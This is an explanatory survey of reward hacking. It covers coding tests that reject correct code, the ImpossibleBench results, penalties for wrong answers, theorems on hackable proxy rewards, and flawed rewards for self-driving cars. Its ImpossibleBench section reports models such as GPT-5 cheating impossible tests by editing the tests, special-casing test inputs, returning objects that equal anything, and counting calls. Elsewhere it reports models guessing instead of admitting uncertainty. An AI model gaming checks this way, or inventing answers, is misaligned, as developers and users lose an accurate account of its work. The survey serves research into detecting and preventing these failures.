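In practice, false rejections also tend to cluster on particular problems. An average rate of 40% could mean that the tests are fair for 60% of problems and reject every correct program for the other 40%, so honest work on those would never be rewarded. A model that could tell the two groups apart would get the most reward by working honestly on the first and cheating on the second.

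Training methods such as GRPO, which compare several attempts at the same problem, make this worse. Suppose one of sixteen attempts passes by cheating on a problem whose tests reject every correct program. Its reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average, and training reinforces none of the honest attempts. On a problem with fair tests, where five honest attempts also pass, the cheat's reward is only 1.3 standard deviations above average, and training reinforces each of the five honest solutions equally.

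### Tests that reject correct code

Coding tests can reject many correct programs even after careful checking. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source software. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and the change succeeds if it passes hidden tests. To build the set, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions were removed.

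OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of implementation.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned.
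- In 5.1%, there were other faults.

OpenAI called some tests "narrow" and others "wide", but both kinds are too narrow in the sense used here, since both reject solutions that do what the description says. In one problem with narrow tests, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs ignored information about data types. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a model could fix the fault completely and still fail every test because it had chosen another name. In a problem with wide tests, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once. The description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

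The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. That share amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the problems OpenAI didn't audit. The audit is direct evidence that such tests reject correct code, but not that training on them causes cheating, because SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark and not a training reward. The risk is still relevant to training because developers do reward coding agents for passing tests of this kind, as Together AI did with DeepSWE.

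The audit also found that models were more likely to pass the unfair tests if they had seen the problems during training, because they then had information the descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that this parameter may have been added in a later version of the software, which the model apparently remembered from its training data.

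OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated process with a final human judgement found 27.4% of its 731 public tasks broken, while a separate review by engineers found 34.1% broken. Overly strict tests were again among the main causes. OpenAI explains that programmers originally wrote the tests to confirm one specific change, not to recognise every valid solution.

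Some tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so incomplete that a partial repair could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A benchmark, or a training reward built the same way, can therefore reject good work on some tasks and accept bad work on others.

### Tests that contradict the task

The extreme case is a test that no correct program can pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tests by altering two coding benchmarks. In one version, they changed a single expected result, so that, for example, a function that should return 2 for a certain input had to return 3. In the other, they kept the original test and added a second that contradicted it. They instructed models to follow the written description, and to stop and explain if a test conflicted with it, so any model that passed had cheated.

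The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. When repairing real software, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in which one expected test result had been altered. It cheated on 54% of tasks with contradictory tests, possibly because adding a special case for one input was no longer enough to pass.

Zhong and colleagues identified four methods. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, and some wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. Others wrote code that returned an object that counted as equal to anything, or that counted calls so that the same input gave different results. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

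The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The table gives GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Type of task | Instructions | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short programming problems | Loose | 92% |
| Short programming problems | Strict | 1% |
| Repairs to real software | Loose | 66% |
| Repairs to real software | Strict | 54% |
| Repairs to real software | Strict, with an option to flag the task | 9% |

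The strict instructions told the models to stop if they found a flawed test and not to tailor their code to pass. On short problems, the instructions almost eliminated cheating by GPT-5, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also made models worse at the original, fair tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that loss. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it couldn't stop a model from writing special cases for the tests.

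These experiments tested already-trained models from 2025, so they don't measure what a model learns from impossible tests. They do show how readily models cheat when honest work can't pass. The average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38% when models could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, which fits the idea that honest failure encourages cheating. But repeated submissions also gave models more chances to make a cheat work, so failure may not explain the whole increase.

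If a developer included such tasks in training and rewarded only passing the tests, every reward on them would go to a cheat. The developer could remove the broken tasks after finding them, or give the model an alternative to cheating. Zhong and colleagues tried the second approach by letting models flag a task for human attention, which ended the attempt. This reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. They tested flagging only as an instruction. In training, flagging a broken task would have to earn more reward than failing it. Flagging a sound task would have to earn less than solving it, or the model could avoid hard work by flagging everything.

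### Scoring "I don't know"

A similar problem arises when a model doesn't know the answer to a question. Most designers would prefer "I don't know" to a confident made-up answer, but a checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else scores the honest response the same as a wrong answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that when a correct answer earns 1 point and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn 0, declining to answer is never the best choice. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday is worth 1/365 of a point. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

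Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. The designer chooses a confidence threshold $t$, takes away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, and gives 0 for "I don't know". Answering is then worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-t$ reduces the left side to $p - t$, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

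| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | 20% sure | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold. No single level of caution suits every penalty, but the same model can adjust its caution to each one if the threshold is stated. Several exams for people have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the SAT.

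"Why Language Models Hallucinate" is mainly about benchmarks. Of the ten popular ones it examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up details. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers who train for high scores may encourage guessing. A training reward that gives credit only for right answers favors guessing in the same way.

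Invented answers also have causes other than scoring. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can produce falsehoods after learning from text that contains none, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays before any reinforcement learning. Right-or-wrong scoring helps explain why later training doesn't stop the model from inventing answers.

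A penalty can also be too severe for a model that is still learning. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are right. With a threshold of 0.9, it loses an average of 6 points per answer, so it scores best by declining every question. If training makes it decline, it gets no more practice at answering. Starting with a low threshold and raising it as the model improves would reduce this risk, provided the model learns to judge its own confidence.

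### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by a firm that evaluates AI models, scores answers in roughly the way Kalai and colleagues propose. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The firm also calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

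This rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it failed to get a question right. Artificial Analysis published the first rate below in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the others in late October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
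| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The differences are large, but they don't show how the developers rewarded these models, which also differ in training data, size and default instructions. Even the effort setting seems to matter, since Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high.

A model can guess less without knowing less. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. The newer version removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% isn't directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

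A model can also guess often and still lead the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest main score, 67, with 79% of its answers right. This implies that about 12% were wrong, so it guessed on roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right. A hypothetical model that gets 60% right and 2% wrong would score 58 with a penalty of 1, which is lower than Claude's score. With a penalty of 3, it would score 54, while Claude's answers would score 43. Claude might decline more questions if the instructions stated the higher penalty, so rescoring its existing answers doesn't show which model would do better under that rule.

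## Whether a reward that leaves things out can be safe

Almost every reward leaves out something the designer cares about. Designers can close particular loopholes by adding missing conditions one at a time, but it would help to know in advance which omissions are harmless. Theorems on this question are mostly discouraging, and their results depend heavily on which policies the learner can choose from.

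### Hackable rewards and simplifications

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the true return of a policy π and $J_2(\pi)$ for its proxy return. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ with

$$J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_1(\pi') < J_1(\pi)$$

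Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Some proxy rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so an agent learns nothing from it, and an equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

A simplification is a stricter kind of unhackable proxy. It gives equal returns to at least two policies whose true returns differ, but it never reverses a ranking, and policies with equal true returns always get equal returns under it.

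Suppose a robot chooses a fixed set of rooms to clean from a kitchen worth 2, a bedroom worth 1 and an attic worth 1.

| Rooms cleaned | True value | Proxy counting only the kitchen | Proxy counting only the bedroom and attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom or attic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bedroom and attic | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Kitchen and one other | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 4 | 2 | 2 |

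The kitchen-only proxy is unhackable here because every choice with a proxy reward of 2 has a true value of at least 2, and every choice with a proxy reward of 0 has a true value of at most 2. It isn't a simplification, because cleaning the kitchen alone has the same true value as cleaning the bedroom and attic together, but a higher proxy reward. If the kitchen were worth 2.5, that tie in true value would disappear and the proxy would be a simplification. If it were worth 1.5, the proxy would be hackable.

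The other proxy counts more rooms but is hackable, because switching from the kitchen and bedroom to the bedroom and attic raises the proxy from 1 to 2 while lowering the true value from 3 to 2. Skalse and colleagues explain that in examples like this, an omission is harmless if the omitted things together matter less than any single thing the proxy includes.

### Allowing chance

Suppose the robot can make some of its choices at random. If it always cleans the bedroom and attic, and cleans the kitchen 40% of the time, its true value averages 2.8 and its kitchen-only proxy averages 0.8. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 2 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy but lowers the true value. The kitchen-only proxy is therefore hackable too.

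Making the kitchen more important doesn't help. If it were worth 10, a robot that always cleaned the other rooms and cleaned the kitchen 90% of the time would have a true value of 11 and a proxy value of 9. Cleaning only the kitchen would score 10 on both.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Their theorem assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that there are at least two actions, and that the agent can reach every state. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy whose action probabilities the learner can adjust slightly in any way without leaving the set. Any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set must be equivalent on it.

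The set of all stationary policies, which choose action probabilities from the current state alone, meets this condition. So do the set of policies whose return is within any positive margin of the best and the set of nearly deterministic policies, which favour one action in each state but can sometimes take others. The theorem therefore still applies when a designer considers only good policies, or only policies that rarely act at random.

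The reason is that a policy's return adds up the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there (its visit count). For the cleaning robot, the visit counts are the chances of cleaning each room. Suppose each chance is 50%. Raising the kitchen's chance by 10 percentage points and lowering the bedroom's by 30 raises the kitchen-only proxy by 0.2 but lowers the true value by 0.1. Whenever two rewards assign values in different proportions, some small trade like this raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping doesn't create such a trade, because neither changes the ranking of policies.

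### Finite sets of policies

The result for finite sets of policies is more encouraging. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any true reward, such a set has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. This covers the set of all policies that never act at random in a finite environment, including the robot's fixed sets of rooms.

The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite, which reverses every ranking of one policy above another. Two policies must tie before they can change places, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that assigns equal value to some policies the true reward ranks differently, but doesn't reverse any ranking.

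Skalse and colleagues required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring visit counts that don't all lie on one line. With just two policies that differ in true return, for example, every proxy either ranks them correctly and is equivalent, reverses them and is hackable, or makes them tie and is trivial.

Even with this correction, the theorem has limited practical use. It guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but the bedroom-and-attic proxy shows that a particular omission can still be unsafe. Constructing a safe proxy by the method in the proof would also require knowing the true reward.

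### Omitted attributes that compete for resources

In this example, cleaning the kitchen takes nothing away from the other rooms. But in many real tasks, improving one thing uses time, money or attention that something else needs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses rewards that leave things out, assuming this kind of tradeoff.

In their model, a person values several attributes and always wants more of each. A shared constraint limits the attributes, so increasing one leaves less room to increase the others. The robot is given a fixed proxy that increases with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest, and it maximizes that proxy.

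If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes, and score higher.

The lowest possible level of an omitted attribute might still be tolerable. For their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for any utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a compact set. Optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

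One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose each score starts at 4, an invented value, and can't fall below 0.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Total utility |
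|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 each | 4 each | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5.83 each | 4 each | 19.7 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps while there are spare resources, then does harm when further gains come at the expense of diversity and well-being, so a designer who stopped watching after the second stage would have seen only improvement.

### What updating the reward requires

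Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, so any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But this requires the robot to avoid affecting many things, most of them unknown.

In the second, a person regularly replaces the proxy or switches the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself. A robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first update, so the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Updating guarantees improvement under these conditions:

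- The robot doesn't waste resources, so it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one that counts.
- Each new proxy covers the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use.
- The robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates.
- The robot doesn't interfere with the person's ability to update the proxy.

At the second stage in the table, a small amount of resources adds about 1.5 times as much utility through well-being as through revenue, so the designer should switch the proxy to diversity and well-being. With suitable proxies, combining both remedies eventually reaches the best possible state, which here is a score of 5 for everything and a total of 20.

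All this assumes that the person knows which attributes matter most at each update. Knowing this is easier than writing a complete reward, but in the recommendation example it would mean measuring community well-being, which the designers left out because it was hard to measure.

A proxy can also fail without ignoring any attribute. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered too few kinds of proxy. A proxy might respond to every attribute but be simpler than the true objective. Cross and colleagues found a condition under which such proxies can still be catastrophic, meaning optimising them without limit drives true value to its minimum.

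They also studied a test that guarantees an agent's values are correct in all but a small share of states. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic set of values can pass as soon as the test permits one error. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. It values three of the four settings correctly but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, so an agent that was wrong about fewer than 0.1% of them could still make the fatal mistake. This shows that a dangerous agent could pass the test, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

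### Tasks that no reward can express

Skalse and colleagues assume that the true objective is a reward that depends on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether every task can be expressed as such a reward. A Markov reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history.

Suppose the robot should clean exactly one of two rooms, and it doesn't matter which. Cleaning the kitchen earns $k$, cleaning the bedroom earns $b$, and leaving a room dirty earns 0. The two acceptable policies must tie, so $k=b$. They must also beat doing nothing, so $k>0$. But then cleaning both rooms earns $2k$, which is more than $k$. So no values of $k$ and $b$ work if the reward for one room can't depend on whether the robot has cleaned the other.

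Abel and colleagues give a similar example with two abstract states. Another of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, where any direction is acceptable. They consider three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they prove that some task in some environment has no suitable Markov reward. They consider only deterministic policies and finite environments.

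The answer also depends on how strictly the reward must match the task. Suppose the robot may clean at most one room. A penalty of 1 per room gives 0 for cleaning nothing, −1 for cleaning one room and −2 for cleaning both, so every acceptable policy earns more than the unacceptable one. But if all acceptable policies must earn the same reward, the penalty must be zero, and cleaning both rooms then earns that reward too.

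Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but the designer has to know the environment to use it. They show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

Memory can remove some of these obstacles. If the state records which rooms the robot has cleaned, the designer can reward the first room and penalise the second. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) mentions a simple way to construct states that resolves one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a policy ranking that reward machines can express but Markov rewards can't.

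### How often learners find the bad trade

Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking." A robot that always cleans the bedroom and attic, and cleans the kitchen 40% of the time, can increase its kitchen-only reward by cleaning the kitchen more often. It gains no reward by neglecting the other rooms, so the true value of its behavior could rise from 2.8 to 4. Neglect becomes likely only if cleaning the other rooms has a drawback, such as leaving less time for the kitchen.

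The definition also counts reversals that no learner would encounter. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. But a policy that did so would have a low proxy return and a high true return, and the existence of such a policy is enough to make the reward hackable.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy reward ends up lowering the true return. They generated small environments with random true rewards, and proxy rewards that ranged from close to the true reward to unrelated to it. They optimised each proxy with increasing intensity. In 19.3% of cases, the true return fell from an earlier peak.

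The theorem on open sets implies that nearly all of those proxies were hackable, so most hackable proxies did no harm of this kind. But 19.3% isn't an estimate for real tasks, because the environments were small, people don't choose proxies at random, and the figure includes drops of any size.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops geometrically. At first, optimisation moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which usually helps the true objective too. Eventually some action probabilities reach 0 or 1, and the policy has to change direction. After each turn, the same amount of change in the policy raises the proxy return by less, and may lead away from the true objective.

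Their remedy is to stop when a further change satisfies

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved in visit counts}} < \sin(\theta)\times\text{size of the proxy reward}$$

Here θ is the largest angle the designer believes possible between the proxy and the true reward when each is treated as an arrow. For the cleaning robot, the arrows are (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1), which are about 35° apart, so the threshold is about 1.15. Cleaning the kitchen more often raises the proxy reward by 2 per unit of distance, so the rule allows it to continue. The trade that raised the kitchen's chance by 10 points and lowered the bedroom's by 30 raises the proxy reward by only about 0.63 per unit, so the rule prevents it.

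The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop if any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would still improve. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the original definition too restrictive. They compare each policy with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces, and they define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy.

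Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. The car that stops on a highway ramp breaks this correlation by doing something human drivers almost never do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for straying from the base policy, and prove that

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each $G$ is the gain in return over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward, and $r$ is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how much the two policies differ in what they visit and do. The bound applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

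Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1 standard deviation. With a divergence of 1.5, the true return must improve by at least 0.33 standard deviations. Once the divergence passes about 2.8, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

The table gives the true reward in four of their experiments, where higher is better. Traffic and blood sugar are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
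|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not reported |

The penalty prevented hacking in all four tasks, but the epidemic policy improved little on its base policy and performed far worse than a policy trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also report the penalty strength that worked best, which a designer couldn't identify without measuring the true reward, although a range of strengths worked. In the blood-sugar task, they treat health as the true objective and insulin cost as the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' setup.

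The penalty should cover the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but it can gradually take a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. In the epidemic and blood-sugar tasks, penalising only changes in action did not meaningfully improve on the base policy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restricts the comparison further, to a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. It proves that the repaired reward is unhackable on this pair, meaning that moving from the first policy to the second can't raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies a learner passes through during training.

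### Tolerating small reversals

A designer may be willing to accept small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out the consequences for a related problem, in which the reward is right but the learner trains in an inaccurate model of the world. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions, measured as the total difference in probability, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model and the real world can't disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions if

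$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$$

With an error of 0.0001 and a discount factor of 0.99, this simplified bound rules out reversals larger than about 1, out of a maximum return of 100. At a discount factor of 0.999, the limit rises to about 100, out of a maximum return of 1,000. Planning ten times as far ahead therefore raises the limit a hundredfold. The paper also gives a tighter bound.

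### More capable agents

A reward may leave out more as an agent gains more ways to act. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. The paper assumes that the number of aspects of quality a designer cares about grows with the combinations of tools an agent can use, while the number of checks grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. With one check per tool, and each check covering one pair, coverage would fall from 22% to 2%. This conclusion depends on the assumption about growth. Coverage could avoid falling if few combinations mattered, or if one check of the final result covered many of them.

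In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed reward for outcomes, in settings where most possible outcomes are far worse than the present state. They prove that, under their conditions, a safe reward would need an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences.

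Incompetence offers some protection against catastrophe in this model. An untrained robot falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent one could rearrange the world to satisfy an arbitrary reward. A coding agent that takes random actions is unlikely to get a harmful change accepted into an energy grid's software. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

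Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that most reward hacking reported in earlier work was benign and that designers could usually fix the objective. Their theorem applies when the objective stays fixed, not when a designer can still correct it. When correction is possible, their conditions matter, especially that the agent acts slowly enough for someone to intervene and doesn't prevent the correction.

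## How designers choose rewards and look for loopholes

Most designers look for flaws in a reward by training an agent and watching what it does. A few lines of arithmetic can reveal some flaws before training, and a review of rewards for self-driving cars found many such flaws in published work.

### A crash compared with a parked car

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers and worked out the complete reward function for ten of them. Nine of these reward functions allowed a simple test, which compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. Everybody affected would prefer the parked car, so its return should be higher.

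Knox illustrates the test with a reward of 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. The two returns are

$$1+1+1+1-1=3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0+0+0+0+0=0$$

so the crash comes out ahead. Seven of the nine published rewards had the same fault. One of the seven, from a 2019 paper by Min and colleagues, charges 10 for a collision and pays up to 1 per step for speed. At 60 kilometres per hour the car earns 0.5 per step, so 20 steps at that speed pay for a collision.

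Any real driving policy has some chance of crashing, and the reward determines how much of that risk extra progress is worth. This tradeoff would disappear if the car could learn never to crash, because completing the drive earns more than crashing or staying parked.

Raising the crash penalty to 5 makes Knox's illustration pass the test, since the crash halfway now earns 4 − 5 = −1. But if the whole drive has eight stretches, a car that crashes after seven of them earns 7 − 5 = 2, which again beats parking. The test misses this later crash unless the designer thinks to compare it with parking.

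### Kilometres per collision

Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward accepts. If a completed drive is better than parking and parking is better than a crash, there is some probability $p$ of completing the drive at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as parking:

$$p\,G_{\text{complete}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}=G_{\text{parked}}$$

Each $G$ is a return, and Knox calls $p$ the indifference point. Together, $p$ and the length of the drive give a number of kilometres per collision, which the review compared with the records of three groups of American drivers: those aged 50 to 60, those aged 16 and 17, and drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

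Suppose the drive with eight stretches is 10 kilometres long and the crash penalty is 9. A crash anywhere on the drive now scores worse than parking. A completed drive earns 8 and a crash halfway earns −5, so driving breaks even with parking when $p$, the probability of finishing, is 5/13. That allows eight crashes in 13 drives, or about one every 11 kilometres. For the break-even point to be one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 80,000.

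The seven rewards that failed the first test have no indifference point. They give a crash more reward than parking, so driving scores higher than parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

Passing the first test doesn't make a reward safe either. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing intersections with partly hidden traffic passed it. The reward is 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. Ignoring the step penalty, crossing has a higher expected reward than staying put as long as fewer than one attempt in 11 ends in a collision.

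The training program can also shrink a very large penalty. Knox warns about clipping, where the program limits every reward to a fixed range. If that range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 80,000 becomes a penalty of 1, and crashing halfway earns 3 again.

### Extra rewards that nobody separates

Of the 13 driving papers that used shaping rewards, Knox and colleagues examined eight in full. None of the eight described which part of the reward was the true objective and which part was there to help learning. None used a form of shaping known to leave the best policy unchanged, or discussed whether its own form was safe. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and one of them mentioned that it could do harm.

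Three of the eight also reported their results as accumulated reward, which hides the problem because an agent that learned to drive halfway and crash would appear on such a graph as an improvement from 0 to 3. Readers would have struggled to check, since nine of the ten papers the review reconstructed left out details that only their authors could supply.

Knox advises designers to write a reward for the true objective first, add any shaping as a separate term, and plot both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the agent is exploiting the shaping. Keeping the two terms separate also lets the designer use a different discount factor for each.

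### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Knox and colleagues learned by email how the rewards in eight driving papers were designed. In all eight cases, the researchers had used trial and error: they wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at the result, changed the reward and trained again. The practice extends beyond driving. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experienced users of reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way.

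A designer who chooses a reward by trial and error tests it with one algorithm and one set of settings, so the reward may suit only those. Booth and colleagues looked for this in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 10% at each step, and it is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

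A reward here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, training ten agents on each under several discount factors and learning rates. They scored each reward by how many steps its agents spent fed over all of training.

One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, agents using this reward averaged about 47 fed steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 with a discount factor of 0.99. Across all the rewards, rankings under different settings were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

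Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Among 107 rewards written by people, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward averaged 46 fed steps per episode with the DDQN algorithm and almost none with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test with 30 new runs, the averages were about 28 and 3. The gap was expected to narrow because they had picked this reward as an extreme case.

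These correlations probably overstate how often a reward is wrong for an algorithm. The score counts fed steps throughout training, so a reward that leads slowly to the right behaviour scores badly, and random variation between runs also moves the correlations towards zero. The correlations are still a good reason not to copy a reward from a paper that used a different algorithm. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the true objective, which gives 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry.

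### Scoring each moment by itself

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same task. The participants had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a thorough course in it. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could earn a $10 bonus if the resulting agent was among the ten best.

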